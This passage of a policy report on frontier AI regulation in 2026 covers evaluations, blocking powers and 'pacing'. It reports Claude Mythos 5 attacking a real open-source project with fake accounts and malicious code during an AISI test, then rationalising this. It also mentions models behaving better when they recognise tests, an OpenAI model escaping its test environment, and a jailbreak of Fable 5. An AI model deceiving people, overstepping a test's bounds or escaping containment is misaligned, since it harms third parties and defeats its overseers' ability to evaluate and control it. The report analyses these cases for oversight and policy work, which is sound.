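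The review also came late. It covered the models Anthropic had in mid-July but appeared nearly four months later. When progress is twice as fast as it used to be, four months brings as much change as eight months once did.

### The UK institute's test of Claude Mythos 5

In July 2026 AISI tested whether several models could retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, a type of exercise called capture-the-flag. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that AISI deliberately left internet access on, which was its normal practice then, and ran the models without the usual cyber safeguards. In 9 of 43 runs, Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations.

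In the worst case, the model tried to insert malicious code into a public software project unrelated to the test. It created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer, who decides which changes to accept. The project did not accept the code, and AISI found no evidence of harm, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026). AISI learned of the problem when its security team noticed data leaving the testing system through an anonymity network. AISI acknowledged that its own design choices had partly enabled the behaviour. Anthropic called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty" and published its own investigation on the same day as AISI's.

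During the test, Mythos 5 had described the maintainer as part of the simulation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tried to find out whether this was an honest mistake. On long tasks, a model periodically summarises its work and continues from the summary. The researchers took the summary Mythos 5 was working from just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. They then let the model continue in a simulation where it could do no harm.

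Even with all 16 additions, Mythos 5 continued the attack in every sample. Yet when the researchers stopped and asked it directly, it usually said that an attack would be out of bounds and would harm a real person. When a further section told it not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25 samples. The researchers concluded that it had probably engaged in "motivated reasoning", because its clearly invalid arguments always favoured continuing its task. An evaluator who only questioned Mythos 5 about the situation would have got a reassuring answer.

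#### Better behaviour or better detection of tests

The institute then ran eight models through 100 other simulated scenarios to see how often they would try to deliver malicious code to a target outside the exercise. Mythos 5 did so in 60% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 32%. Mythos 5.1, the model that Anthropic had released without the institute testing it first, did so in 0.3%, and the newer Claude Opus 5.5 never did.

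These results do not show that Anthropic had fixed the fault, because its newer models were also much more likely to suspect that their behaviour was being tested. Mythos 5 considered this possibility in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell whether the later models behaved better or just recognised tests better. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reported that Anthropic and AISI disagreed about the explanation.

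In 89% of runs, GPT-6 Astra correctly stated that its tool results were fabricated, so its attacks may exaggerate what it would do in a real setting. But models can be wrong about this. Mythos 5 called a real person a simulation, and some models have said they were in a simulation while doing real work. The researchers therefore recommended that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model says that nothing around it is real.

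Embedded evaluators could avoid part of this problem by studying records of models' ordinary work, where there is no test to recognise. They would still need to understand why a model acted as it did. The AISI team relied heavily on the full reasoning that models write out before they act, and called this access crucial to understanding the incident. Developers do not normally publish all of this reasoning.

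### What stands in the way

METR's *Updates*, a list of its publications, shows how much outside evaluation depends on one organisation. By early November 2026, METR had published four reviews of Anthropic's risk reports that year. It had also evaluated new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release, and had tried to defeat both companies' systems for monitoring their own AI agents, finding new weaknesses each time. If METR's methods miss a kind of problem, the public may not learn of it at either company.

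Finding people with the right skills is a bigger obstacle than the number of people required. METR's study of AI research at Anthropic took about 27 person-weeks. If each of five developers needed a study of that size twice a year for each of the four risks in Anthropic's framework, the 40 studies would take about 1,100 person-weeks, or a year's work for roughly two dozen people. METR received funding commitments of about $71 million in six months, so a team of that size seems affordable. But evaluators need to understand frontier models well, and the companies they would be evaluating also want to hire them. They also need expertise in the specific risk, so a specialist in AI research could not replace one in biological weapons.

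Evaluators also depend on the companies for access, and this concern influenced METR's wording in its report on the Hugging Face attack. METR has the same incentive to be tactful with Anthropic, even though it takes no payment. A legal right of access would weaken this incentive because a company could no longer respond to criticism by withdrawing access. This is a strong argument for making evaluation compulsory, even for a company that currently cooperates well.

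Evaluations can themselves be dangerous. AISI's test gave Mythos 5 an opportunity to attack a real project. In the four incidents that Anthropic found in its records, an outside partner had built the tests. Claude was told it had no internet connection, but a configuration error had given it one. AISI has since tightened its security, on the principle that a test environment must prevent harm no matter how the model behaves (AISI, 2026).

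Evaluators with deep access also become targets for attackers. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public AI models in March and probed its systems in May. It believes they reached no sensitive information but considered both incidents near misses. Anthropic's framework would require evaluators to protect themselves in proportion to the access they receive. This is sensible but would make it more expensive for new organisations to enter the field.

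Finally, a developer can ignore what an evaluator finds. METR (2026) judged in May that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because the report relied on a staff survey with too few respondents and poorly framed questions. METR agreed with the conclusion, so the flaws in the argument may have made little practical difference. But if METR had disagreed, Anthropic would have been just as free to continue. The June framework would let a government act on an evaluator's finding, with penalties ranging from fines to a ban on releasing new models.

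## Government power to stop a model's release

Blocking authority is the legal power to prevent, reverse or penalise a dangerous release. In its June 2026 framework, Anthropic was more tentative about this power than about disclosure or testing. It saw "much room for debate" about the design and gave legislators a set of options.

### The framework's enforcement options

A government agency would read each developer's system cards, risk reports and independent evaluations. It could act if it found one of four violations:

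- The developer has not completed and published the required reports or evaluation.
- The evaluator was unqualified or had an interest in the result.
- The evaluator had too little time or access to do the job properly.
- The developer's own assessment or the independent evaluation found that its models, as deployed, pose a significant risk of catastrophe even with their safeguards working.

Only the last violation is about the danger of the model itself. Treating the others as violations keeps a developer from avoiding a bad result by making the evaluation meaningless. If a developer gave its evaluator only two days with a new model and the evaluator found nothing, the agency could act without proving that the model was dangerous.

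The mildest remedy is a fine for releasing a model with poorly controlled risks. The agency could also forbid the developer from releasing more models until it corrects the violation. The agency would restrict a model already in use only in extreme cases.

Anthropic suggests several safeguards against abuse of these powers:

- **Enforcement through courts.** The agency would have to sue for a remedy. If a catastrophe were imminent, a provisional order could take effect at once and lapse unless a court upheld it.
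- **Limited discretion.** The agency could act only on the four violations, never on its own assessment of the risk.
- **Equal treatment.** Models of equal ability would have to meet the same standards, whoever made them.
- **Fast judicial review.** A developer could quickly challenge a remedy in court.

The strength of the power would depend on how legislators combined these. The limit on the agency's discretion matters most, because it leaves the hardest judgement to the evaluator. If an evaluator wrongly concluded that a model was safe, the agency could not act, even if its own scientists disagreed, unless it found the evaluator's qualifications, independence, time or access inadequate.

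### What a fine scaled to revenue would change

The framework would also impose civil penalties on developers that skip an evaluation, fail to publish a safety framework or do not report an incident. The penalties would rise with repeated violations and with the company's global revenue. Anthropic did not propose a percentage of revenue, so comparing the penalties with California's cap of $1 million per violation requires assuming one.

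Suppose the rate is 1%. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.29 billion, or about $32.6 billion at an annual rate, so the fine would be

0.01 × $32.6 billion = $326 million

Suppose a required evaluation would delay a release by a month and cost the company 5% of that month's revenue, about $136 million. If the maximum penalty were $1 million, a company that cared only about money would skip the evaluation even if it were certain the government would find out. With the 1% fine, it would skip the evaluation only if it put the chance of discovery below 136/326, or about 42%. With a 3% fine, the maximum under the EU's AI Act for developers of general-purpose models, that threshold falls to 14%.

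A 1% fine would be $5 million for a company with $500 million in revenue, so the fine is proportionate for smaller developers too. But it deters only violations that someone is likely to discover, and outside evaluators are the main people who would discover them.

### The comparison with aircraft

Amodei based his approach to AI regulation on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft. In the essay he published with Anthropic's framework, he argued that frontier models, like aircraft, are essential to the economy but can kill many people if companies design them badly.

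Anthropic's framework would not require a developer to get government permission before releasing a model, whereas the FAA must approve an aircraft's design before any airline carries passengers in it. The developer would publish a system card at release, but the evaluator's latest review might be several months old by then. The framework is closer to how the United States regulates cars, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles and the government can order a recall.

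The FAA also knows far more about failure than an AI regulator would. Investigators have studied crashes for decades, using flight recorders, and engineers understand how metal cracks and engines fail. Engineers can therefore work to a numerical target. Under FAA guidance, a fault that would destroy an airliner should occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours.

Nobody could test an aircraft for that long. Engineers instead measure how often each part fails and calculate the rest. If three independent systems each fail once in 1,000 hours, and the aircraft is lost only if all three fail in the same hour, the chance of that is

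(1/1,000)³ = 1/1,000,000,000

An AI regulator has no such failure rates to multiply. Before Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June, the company and outside testers spent thousands of hours trying to break the model's safeguards. None of them found a "universal jailbreak", a technique that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities. Zero failures in 3,000 hours of representative testing would show, with 95% confidence, only that failures occur less than about once per 1,000 hours.

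AI models also face attackers who search for whatever the testers missed, a problem that bad weather does not pose for aircraft. Anthropic uses several layers of defence, much as an aircraft has backup systems, but the layers are not independent, since a prompt that gets past the model may also get past its filters. Some models also behave better when they recognise a test.

Even the FAA's knowledge was not enough to keep the Boeing 737 MAX safe. The agency had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing, and two crashes killed 346 people before it grounded the aircraft in 2019. That history supports Anthropic's rules on evaluators' independence and its request for a power to reverse a release. The comparison is less useful for AI's worst dangers, because aviation became safe partly by learning from crashes, and an AI regulator could not risk learning about engineered pandemics in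 the same way.

### The executive order of 2 June

Amodei wrote that he was grateful for a smaller step the federal government had just taken. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), directed agencies to develop classified tests of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency would use these tests to decide which systems were "covered frontier models". Developers could then choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.

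President Trump had planned to sign the order on 21 May. The White House postponed the ceremony over concerns about American competitiveness and cut the review period from 90 days to 30, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*.

The order covers one of the four dangers in Anthropic's framework, and its relevant section states that it does not authorise any mandatory licence or approval for new models. But it leaves powers under other laws in place, and the administration used one of those powers ten days later.

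### The shutdown of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which are the same underlying system with different safeguards, on Tuesday 9 June. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong filters against hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer filters and went to a small number of Project Glasswing partners.

On 12 June, two days after Anthropic called for government power to block model releases, the US government ordered it to suspend all access to both models by foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) said that the company had to disable the models for every customer to comply. Anthropic later explained that it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Its other models stayed available.

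The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued the order, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). The bureau administers export controls, which also apply inside the United States because giving a foreign national access to controlled technology can count as a "deemed export". The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) described the order as the first known use of these powers against a particular frontier model. When Commerce withdrew the order, it wrote in a letter quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* that a licence was "no longer required". This suggests that the order had imposed a licence requirement, not an absolute ban.

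#### The two accounts

The administration said it feared that hostile actors could bypass the models' safeguards. It had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised concerns with the White House, according to Wall Street Journal reporting cited in Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*.

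Anthropic said that the letter contained no specific details and that officials had described the evidence only orally. In its account, the technique amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws, which programmers do every day to protect their systems. Anthropic then repeated the work with other models. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model Anthropic tested could write the same exploit demonstration, including one of its own small models and Kimi K2.7, from a Chinese company.

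If those results are right, attackers could still get elsewhere whatever the order denied them. Anthropic had an interest in the outcome, but the models Anthropic named were publicly available, so anyone with Amazon's report could repeat the comparison. Anthropic also says that CAISI tested the safeguards and agreed they were extraordinarily strong.

The government's position was more reasonable on the first evening than later. Officials had an exploit from a three-day-old model and could not be sure what else the technique might unlock. That could justify a pause of a few days while experts checked. An 18-day pause is harder to justify, as is a rule that treated a foreign engineer at Anthropic the same as a hostile intelligence service.

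The order also cut off allied governments that were using Mythos to find weaknesses in critical systems. A week earlier, the president had stated in a memorandum that no company should be able to disable an AI system that American forces depend on. Just Security pointed out that the US government had now made Anthropic cut off allies' access, though it would not let a vendor do the same to the United States.

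#### The settlement

Politico reported that officials had asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily and that Amodei had resisted (cited in Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. It lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and both models were back the next day.

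Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to detect and address security risks proactively and to cooperate with the government, according to DW, which cited a letter seen by Reuters. Anthropic's own list of commitments was longer:

- It would give the government earlier access to models that advance abilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards.
- It would promptly report serious jailbreaks and patterns of misuse.
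- It would provide staff and computing power for joint research.
- It would help to develop a voluntary security standard for the industry.

Anthropic also trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. The filter increased refusals of harmless programming requests.

The settlement did not establish when the government should act next time. Anthropic began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a scale for the severity of jailbreaks. It would score each technique on four criteria: how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could use it in a real attack, and how easily others could find it. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique would have scored very low on the first.

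#### How the order differed from Anthropic's proposal

| | Anthropic's framework | The order of 12 June |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Legal basis | A new law on frontier AI | Existing export controls |
| Grounds | One of four listed violations | A report that researchers had bypassed a safeguard |
| Who decides | An agency, possibly only through a court | The Commerce Department |
| Scope | The same standard for all models of equal ability | Two models from one company |
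| Way out | Correct the violation or seek fast judicial review | Negotiate with the department |

Critics thought Anthropic partly deserved the order. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's head of AI research, blamed Amodei's "fear mongering" and wrote that one reaps what one sows. But Anthropic's position was consistent, because it had asked for a power with published grounds and a right of appeal, and the order had neither. The order probably rested on the main export control statute. If so, a lawsuit would have been difficult, because Congress exempted decisions under that law from the usual judicial review of government agencies.

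The episode also shows a weakness in Anthropic's design. Suppose Amazon had found a universal jailbreak that criminals were already using. With limited discretion, the agency could not act on Amazon's report until the developer or its evaluator concluded that the model was dangerous. A provisional court order would shorten the lawsuit but not this wait. A law based on the framework would need to give the agency an emergency power to act on new evidence from anyone, perhaps for only a few days at a time.

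### Favouritism and the leaked October draft

A power to stop releases would let officials reward friends and punish enemies. The compute and revenue thresholds in Anthropic's framework would cover Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and potentially Meta, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. Because the framework would cover so few companies, any decision against one would send customers to the others.

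Anthropic had particular reason to worry because the Defense Department had declared it a "supply-chain risk" earlier in 2026, after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. Nothing in the public record shows that this dispute caused the June order. But Anthropic said rival models could do the same things as its own, and Commerce did not have to explain why it acted against Anthropic, so outsiders could not rule out favouritism. The framework's equal treatment rule would require an agency to explain why it treated one company differently from its rivals.

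By October, this fear seemed to have weakened Anthropic's own proposal. Politico published a draft bill that the company had been circulating to lawmakers. Under the draft, the Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court to stop a model and make its own detailed case, separate from any evaluator's findings. The court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluator. Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the bill might make it harder to stop a dangerous model than it already was.

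The court would also have to consider how an order would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode noted that the draft did not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available. Evaluators could certify their own qualifications, and the Commerce Department could never set standards for them or define what counted as safe. In June Anthropic had suggested licensing or rating evaluators and treated an evaluator's finding of serious danger as grounds for action.

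Hashim said the draft had good provisions on security, containment failures and automated research. After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, promised to revise the draft's language on state law and suggested that later proposals would address some of the other problems.

Court review is a sensible response to what happened in June, but the draft went well beyond it. A court can check whether an agency acted honestly and consistently without deciding a technical dispute from the beginning. Under the draft, an administration could also have avoided the new court process by sending another letter, unless Congress limited the use of export controls on models.

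### Delay and models that stay inside the company

Safety reviews can keep useful products from people who need them. In the essay where he asked for an AI regulator, Amodei also complained that new drugs typically take seven to eight years to get through the regulatory process. Anthropic released new Mythos models in June, September and November 2026, so the 90-day review that the White House first considered would have taken up most or all of the time between releases.

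Anthropic's framework largely avoids this delay because developers would not have to wait for permission. But the agency might learn of a danger only after millions of people had the model. Anthropic accepted that trade-off in June, when its example of a danger was hacking. The trade-off is worse for biological weapons, because one successful attack could be irreversible.

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, has raised a different concern, that a power to stop releases may not cover models used only inside the company that built them. Such a model could sabotage research, escape, or help to build a more capable successor even if no customer used it. The attack on Hugging Face had exposed the same gap. A ban on release might increase the danger if the developer used the unreleased model for its own research instead.

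The framework deals with this only partly. Risk reports would cover the riskiest internal models, and the agency could restrict the "usage" of deployed models. Since Anthropic applies the word "deployed" to internal use elsewhere in the document, the agency could argue that its powers extend to internal use. But the framework does not make this explicit, and it would let a developer use a new model internally for months before the next report. The June export order went further by barring foreign employees from the models, but the restriction was based on nationality, and American staff could still use them.

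### The federal position in December 2026

Congress had not passed a law on frontier AI by early December, but the administration had gone beyond the voluntary approach of its June order. *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that the administration created a Super Intelligence Force, led by the director of national intelligence. The force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes the administration's current approach as, in effect, a requirement for approval before release. Developers therefore face much of the burden of licensing without the published criteria or right of appeal that a statute could provide.

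Legislators have also become more willing to give the government formal power to block a model's release. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators were working in September on a draft that would let Washington block unsafe models and impose a duty of care on AI companies. By 4 December, three other proposals were under consideration. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones.

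| Proposal | Who evaluates models | How the government could stop one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic's framework (June) | Private evaluators at first, ideally a government agency later | Act on one of four violations, possibly only through a court |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent organisations | Block dangerous models, but without binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Refuse the approval that every advanced model would need before release |
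| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Block models that seem unacceptably dangerous; models must meet government safety standards |

The FRONTIER Act is the bill closest to what Anthropic proposed in June. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the original version in July. It would have allowed the government to suspend a model's development as well as its release, according to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supported the bill. Trahan's revision in November expanded the catastrophic risks the bill covers to include AI that improves itself, but Obernolte has not formally backed the new text.

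Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act is the proposal most like aircraft certification because developers would need approval before releasing a model. It follows Amodei's comparison more closely than Anthropic did. Requiring approval would catch a dangerous model before the public had it, but officials would also have to decide on every release, which would create more opportunities for delay and favouritism.

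The SAFE AI Act, from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, goes furthest. Government staff would test models before internal use as well as before release, which directly addresses Greenblatt's concern. Developers would also be liable, even after approval, for unintended actions their models took against third parties. Maloy is a Republican, which makes this the only one of the three with formal support from both parties.

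The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost as soon as the SAFE AI Act became law, but most of the Act's other provisions would take effect 18 months later. Even if Congress passed the Act in January 2027, those provisions would not apply until the middle of 2028. Powerful AI should already exist by then if Amodei's June forecast is right. A January vote is unlikely because the current Congress ends on 3 January, and any bill it has not passed by then will lapse.

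## Limits on the speed of AI development

A power to stop releases does not slow a company that keeps building more capable models for its own use. Since September 2026 Anthropic has also asked for limits on development itself. It calls this "pacing": slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up. In his September essay Amodei wrote that companies would go on training models but would take enough time to make them safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had.

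A pause would stop the training of frontier models for a set period, as an open letter from the Future of Life Institute proposed in 2023. A ban would last indefinitely, or until developers could prove their models safe. Pacing might still allow AI to improve faster than it does today. IFP, a Washington think tank, found the term "pacing" vague and proposed a precise version, in which the government would specify in advance which kinds of automated AI research pose severe risks, and at what thresholds. A company that crossed a threshold would have incentives to move chips and staff from that research to safety work, or to putting existing AI to wider use.

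### From three steps to five principles

Amodei's September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, had three steps:

1. Every frontier company admits embedded evaluators.
2. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

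Anthropic committed itself only to the first step, which it could take alone. In the November sequel, Amodei turned to legislation and outlined five principles for a law that would apply only to companies at or near the frontier:

- Developers would assess the risks each time they began to train a frontier model or use it internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test frontier models. The government could block training and internal use as well as release.
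- Every frontier company would have to admit embedded evaluators.
- Developers would have to wait, at first for 60 to 90 days, before using a significantly more capable model to improve later ones.
- An agency would block the training or deployment of models that reached certain levels of capability without matching gains in safety and security.

The technology analyst Parekh (2026) pointed out in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* that the second and fifth principles together come close to requiring a licence to train AI models. Anthropic had not asked for anything as strong in its June framework. The SAFE AI Act, a bill before Congress, would also let the government limit how fast AI capabilities grow.

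The waiting period limits the speed of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. Amodei treats this as a spectrum. At one end, Anthropic has for years used its models for routine jobs such as writing code to filter data. At the other end, a model would build its successor, which would build its own, with no human intervention or understanding. He thinks that AI cannot do this yet but may be able to soon, and that no company should allow it.

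In September Amodei had considered two ways to pace the frontier, a cap on the computation companies use for capabilities research and capability thresholds. He now prefers thresholds because they reward a company for making its models safer. Lifland (2026), who works at the forecasting group AI Futures Project, prefers the cap in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* because he thinks the science of risk assessment is too immature to prevent disputes over whether a model is safe enough. The argument over whether Anthropic's research had sped up by a factor of 1.97 or 2 suggests he is right to expect such disputes. An agency could measure computation more easily, though a cap would become less effective as researchers learned to do more with the same chips.

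### What the extra time is for

Amodei thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023 because nobody could say what to do with the time. Models then could not act coherently on their own and were not capable of significant deception or cyberattacks. He wrote that studying them to learn about misalignment would have been like experimenting on bacteria to understand human psychology. Current models do misbehave in these ways, so researchers can examine the failures and test remedies. He believes that if researchers had an extra year or two to spend on alignment before models reach critical levels of capability, they could greatly reduce the risk. The delay would also give the public more time to decide how to use the technology.

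This is a good argument about experiments, because a year's delay postpones dangerous models by a year whenever it happens, but researchers can do more with that year if they have advanced models to study. The argument is weaker for governments, which could have used extra time in 2023 to build testing agencies and draft laws, and didn't need deceptive models to examine for that work. A late slowdown also requires someone to recognise the right moment, and competition may be fiercest by then.

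Two developments persuaded Amodei that the moment had come: OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, and since about the summer AI had been advancing "drastically faster", mainly because AI was helping to build AI. Public evidence of faster progress was mixed at the time. As IFP noted, Anthropic's own tests showed its Mythos models on a steeper trend, but Epoch AI's independent tests showed no recent speed-up as of August. Amodei's claim gained much better support in November, when METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before.

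### Employees, rivals and the White House

Employees of the frontier companies had called for preparations to slow down two months before Amodei did. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter published in July, has 1,386 signatories, including Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and a co-founder of Google DeepMind. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and legal tools for slowing down, but did not ask anyone to slow down. The tools are needed because no company or country wants to slow down alone and nobody can yet slow development across the whole frontier.

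The letter gave little evidence for its claims, so IFP examined them. It found empirical support for the claim that companies are getting closer to automating AI research. The claims that this would be dangerous and that pacing would help depended more on qualitative arguments, though IFP thought them serious enough to justify preparation. IFP's 23 recommendations included at least $84 million a year for CAISI, the US testing agency. They also included a data centre designed so that outsiders could verify how its owner used it, since without such technology a rival could promise to slow down and secretly continue.

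OpenAI had already paused its frontier training on its own in August, after an unreleased model escaped its test environment, according to *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026). *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported that shortly before Amodei's essay appeared, Altman told staff that OpenAI might coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals.

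Amodei published the essay on Saturday 12 September. By that night Elon Musk of xAI and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had publicly agreed with him, according to Parekh (2026), in *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’*. OpenAI's Altman endorsed safety evaluations, independent auditors and shared standards, but said that pacing did not mean stopping (Kanchwala, in *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*). Agreeing committed them to little at this stage, because Amodei had not yet said how much slower anyone should go.

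President Trump was hostile to the plan. He declared on social media that whoever wins AI wins, and Washington dismissed the plan as a hoax (Parekh, 2026, *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*). On 29 September, however, Trump brought together OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia to sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The one-page document calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

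Trump called the Accord "morally binding", which means nobody can enforce it in court. Basu summarised its terms as an instruction to press ahead, project optimism and self-police. The Accord therefore supports Amodei's first step but does nothing to slow development. Amodei signed it and called it "a start", while David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility. According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, the White House was considering whether to give the Accord legal force.

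OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, on the same day as Amodei's November essay. In it, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Parekh noted that they named no government role, waiting period or means of enforcement.

### The antitrust problem

American antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to limit what they produce. If Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to train less capable models or to delay training, a court might treat the agreement as an ordinary cartel. Amodei acknowledged in September that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support.

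Six days later, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver to cover safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for one.

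Public statements alone are weak evidence of a conspiracy, since executives can reach the same opinion separately. But the suit makes it riskier for rivals to meet privately and agree on a common speed, because such a meeting would give the plaintiffs the evidence they need. In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, published *AI & Antitrust*, in which most of the antitrust experts who responded opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

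A statute would avoid most of the difficulty. A company that observes a waiting period because the law requires it is not conspiring with anyone, and American courts generally protect competitors who lobby together for a law. Amodei therefore has a legal reason to prefer legislation to a private agreement, in addition to the practical one that a rival could abandon the agreement.

### What Anthropic's own slowdown achieves

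In the November essay, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November until at least January. Anthropic wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment, and it will wait longer if it is not satisfied by January, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Amodei said no security incident had prompted the delay.

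The company also adopted a short version of the waiting period. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for research to make future models more capable, though safety and security staff can use it. More than 100 technical employees are moving from capabilities work to alignment, security and safeguards. Amodei calls these measures experiments, so Anthropic could drop them.

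Amodei described six weeks as "very substantial" in a race where American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart (Lotz). Lifland's modelling suggests that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate. The postponement is shorter than the delay mainly because research continues in the meantime. When training starts in January, Anthropic can use any better methods its staff have found, and so make up most of the lost time. Amodei's description is still fair commercially, since a rival could have the better product on sale for six weeks.

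A waiting period would slow progress more because it would apply to every new model. Lifland estimated the delay to two milestones, and *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) gives similar estimates for superintelligence.

| Waiting period | Full automation of AI research | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | Superintelligence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
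| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days (for a 60-day wait) |

Both sets of estimates come from the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, so they are not independent. Lifland also generously assumed that the 60- to 90-day rule would begin in January 2027 and cover every small improvement to a model. Even so, the estimated delays are much shorter than the "extra year or two" that Amodei wanted. Gould and Bostock explain that researchers would keep using the best model already available to them, which is only slightly worse than the new one.

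In their estimate, each day of a 60-day wait delays superintelligence by 126/60, or 2.1 days. At that rate, a delay of one year would require a wait of

365 / 2.1 ≈ 174 days

The true figure is probably higher, because the 14-day wait gained 2.6 days for each day of waiting, which suggests diminishing returns. Amodei's proposal would let an agency lengthen the wait substantially, so a law based on it could in principle gain the year he wants, which the 14-day version cannot do. However, the two- or three-day delay to pretraining may be worth more than its length suggests if Anthropic uses the six weeks to fix weaknesses that a thief or a misaligned model could exploit.

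### Slowing down without losing to China

Amodei wants democracies to slow down and still build powerful AI before authoritarian states do. Suppose American companies lead China by L months, and both have been progressing at the same speed. The Americans then slow to a fraction r of that speed, and China does not. China catches up after

L / (1 − r) months

A country that slows its AI development cannot gain more time than its lead without being overtaken, however small the slowdown. If the United States had a nine-month lead and slowed to half speed, China would catch up in 18 months, and the United States would then be nine months behind where it would otherwise have been. If the United States slowed to three-quarters speed instead, China would take 36 months to catch up, but the time gained would again be nine months.

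Amodei puts the American lead at no more than 6 to 12 months in most cases, so using all of it would allow a slowdown of at most a year, the lower end of his range of one to two years. A larger lead would make slowing down easier, which is one reason he supports chip export controls. IFP also recommended extending the lead to gain time. But a government with a larger lead might prefer to keep it, and China might be less willing to negotiate with a country that was trying to hold it back.

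*America First*, a Substack essay, suggests a way around the limit. Chinese companies appear to rely partly on distillation of American models, so they might slow down if American companies did. If half of China's progress depended on American progress, the lead in the example would shrink half as fast, and the time gained would double to 18 months. The essay says this is speculation and that nobody has measured the dependence. It also discusses American companies withholding new capabilities from the public while continuing to advance internally. That might preserve their lead, but the research Amodei most wants to slow would continue.

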